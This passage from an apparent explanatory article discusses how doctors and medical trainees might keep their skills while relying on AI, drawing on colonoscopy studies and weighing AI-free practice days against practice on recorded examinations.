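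Medicine has less of a tradition to build on. *AI as Teammate* proposes that trainees do some tasks only with human experts, either because the tasks call for judgement that AI can't replicate or because the trainees would lose too much by delegating them. Trainees who think they are doing well are unlikely to volunteer for extra practice, which is a reason not to let them choose when to practise. In a study the paper describes, at least 95 per cent of 157 first-year medical students overestimated how well they had taken a patient's history or carried out an examination.

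The colonoscopy studies don't show whether regular work without AI preserves a skill. The Polish and Japanese doctors both regularly worked without AI, but only the Polish detection rate fell. The Norwegian doctors didn't regularly work without AI, yet they stayed about as good as before. To find out whether such work helps, hospitals would have to randomly assign some doctors to have AI-free days, let the others use AI throughout, and later test both groups without AI.

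AI-free days also put patients at risk, which simulator sessions don't. If AI helps as much elsewhere as it did at the US veterans' hospitals, then for every 100 colonoscopies that doctors do without it for practice, about four or five more patients go home with an undetected adenoma. Doctors who used AI every day but kept their skill through other practice would avoid those extra misses.

Recorded examinations might provide that practice. Doctors could watch videos without the AI's boxes, mark the growths they see, and then find out what they missed. A hospital could choose recordings in which the AI had failed, so that a doctor who would otherwise meet one such case a year could see 20 in an afternoon. But watching a video doesn't involve steering the camera, and doctors who know they are being tested will probably look harder than they do in routine work. Hospitals would need to check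 whether the practice carries over to real patients before relying on it.
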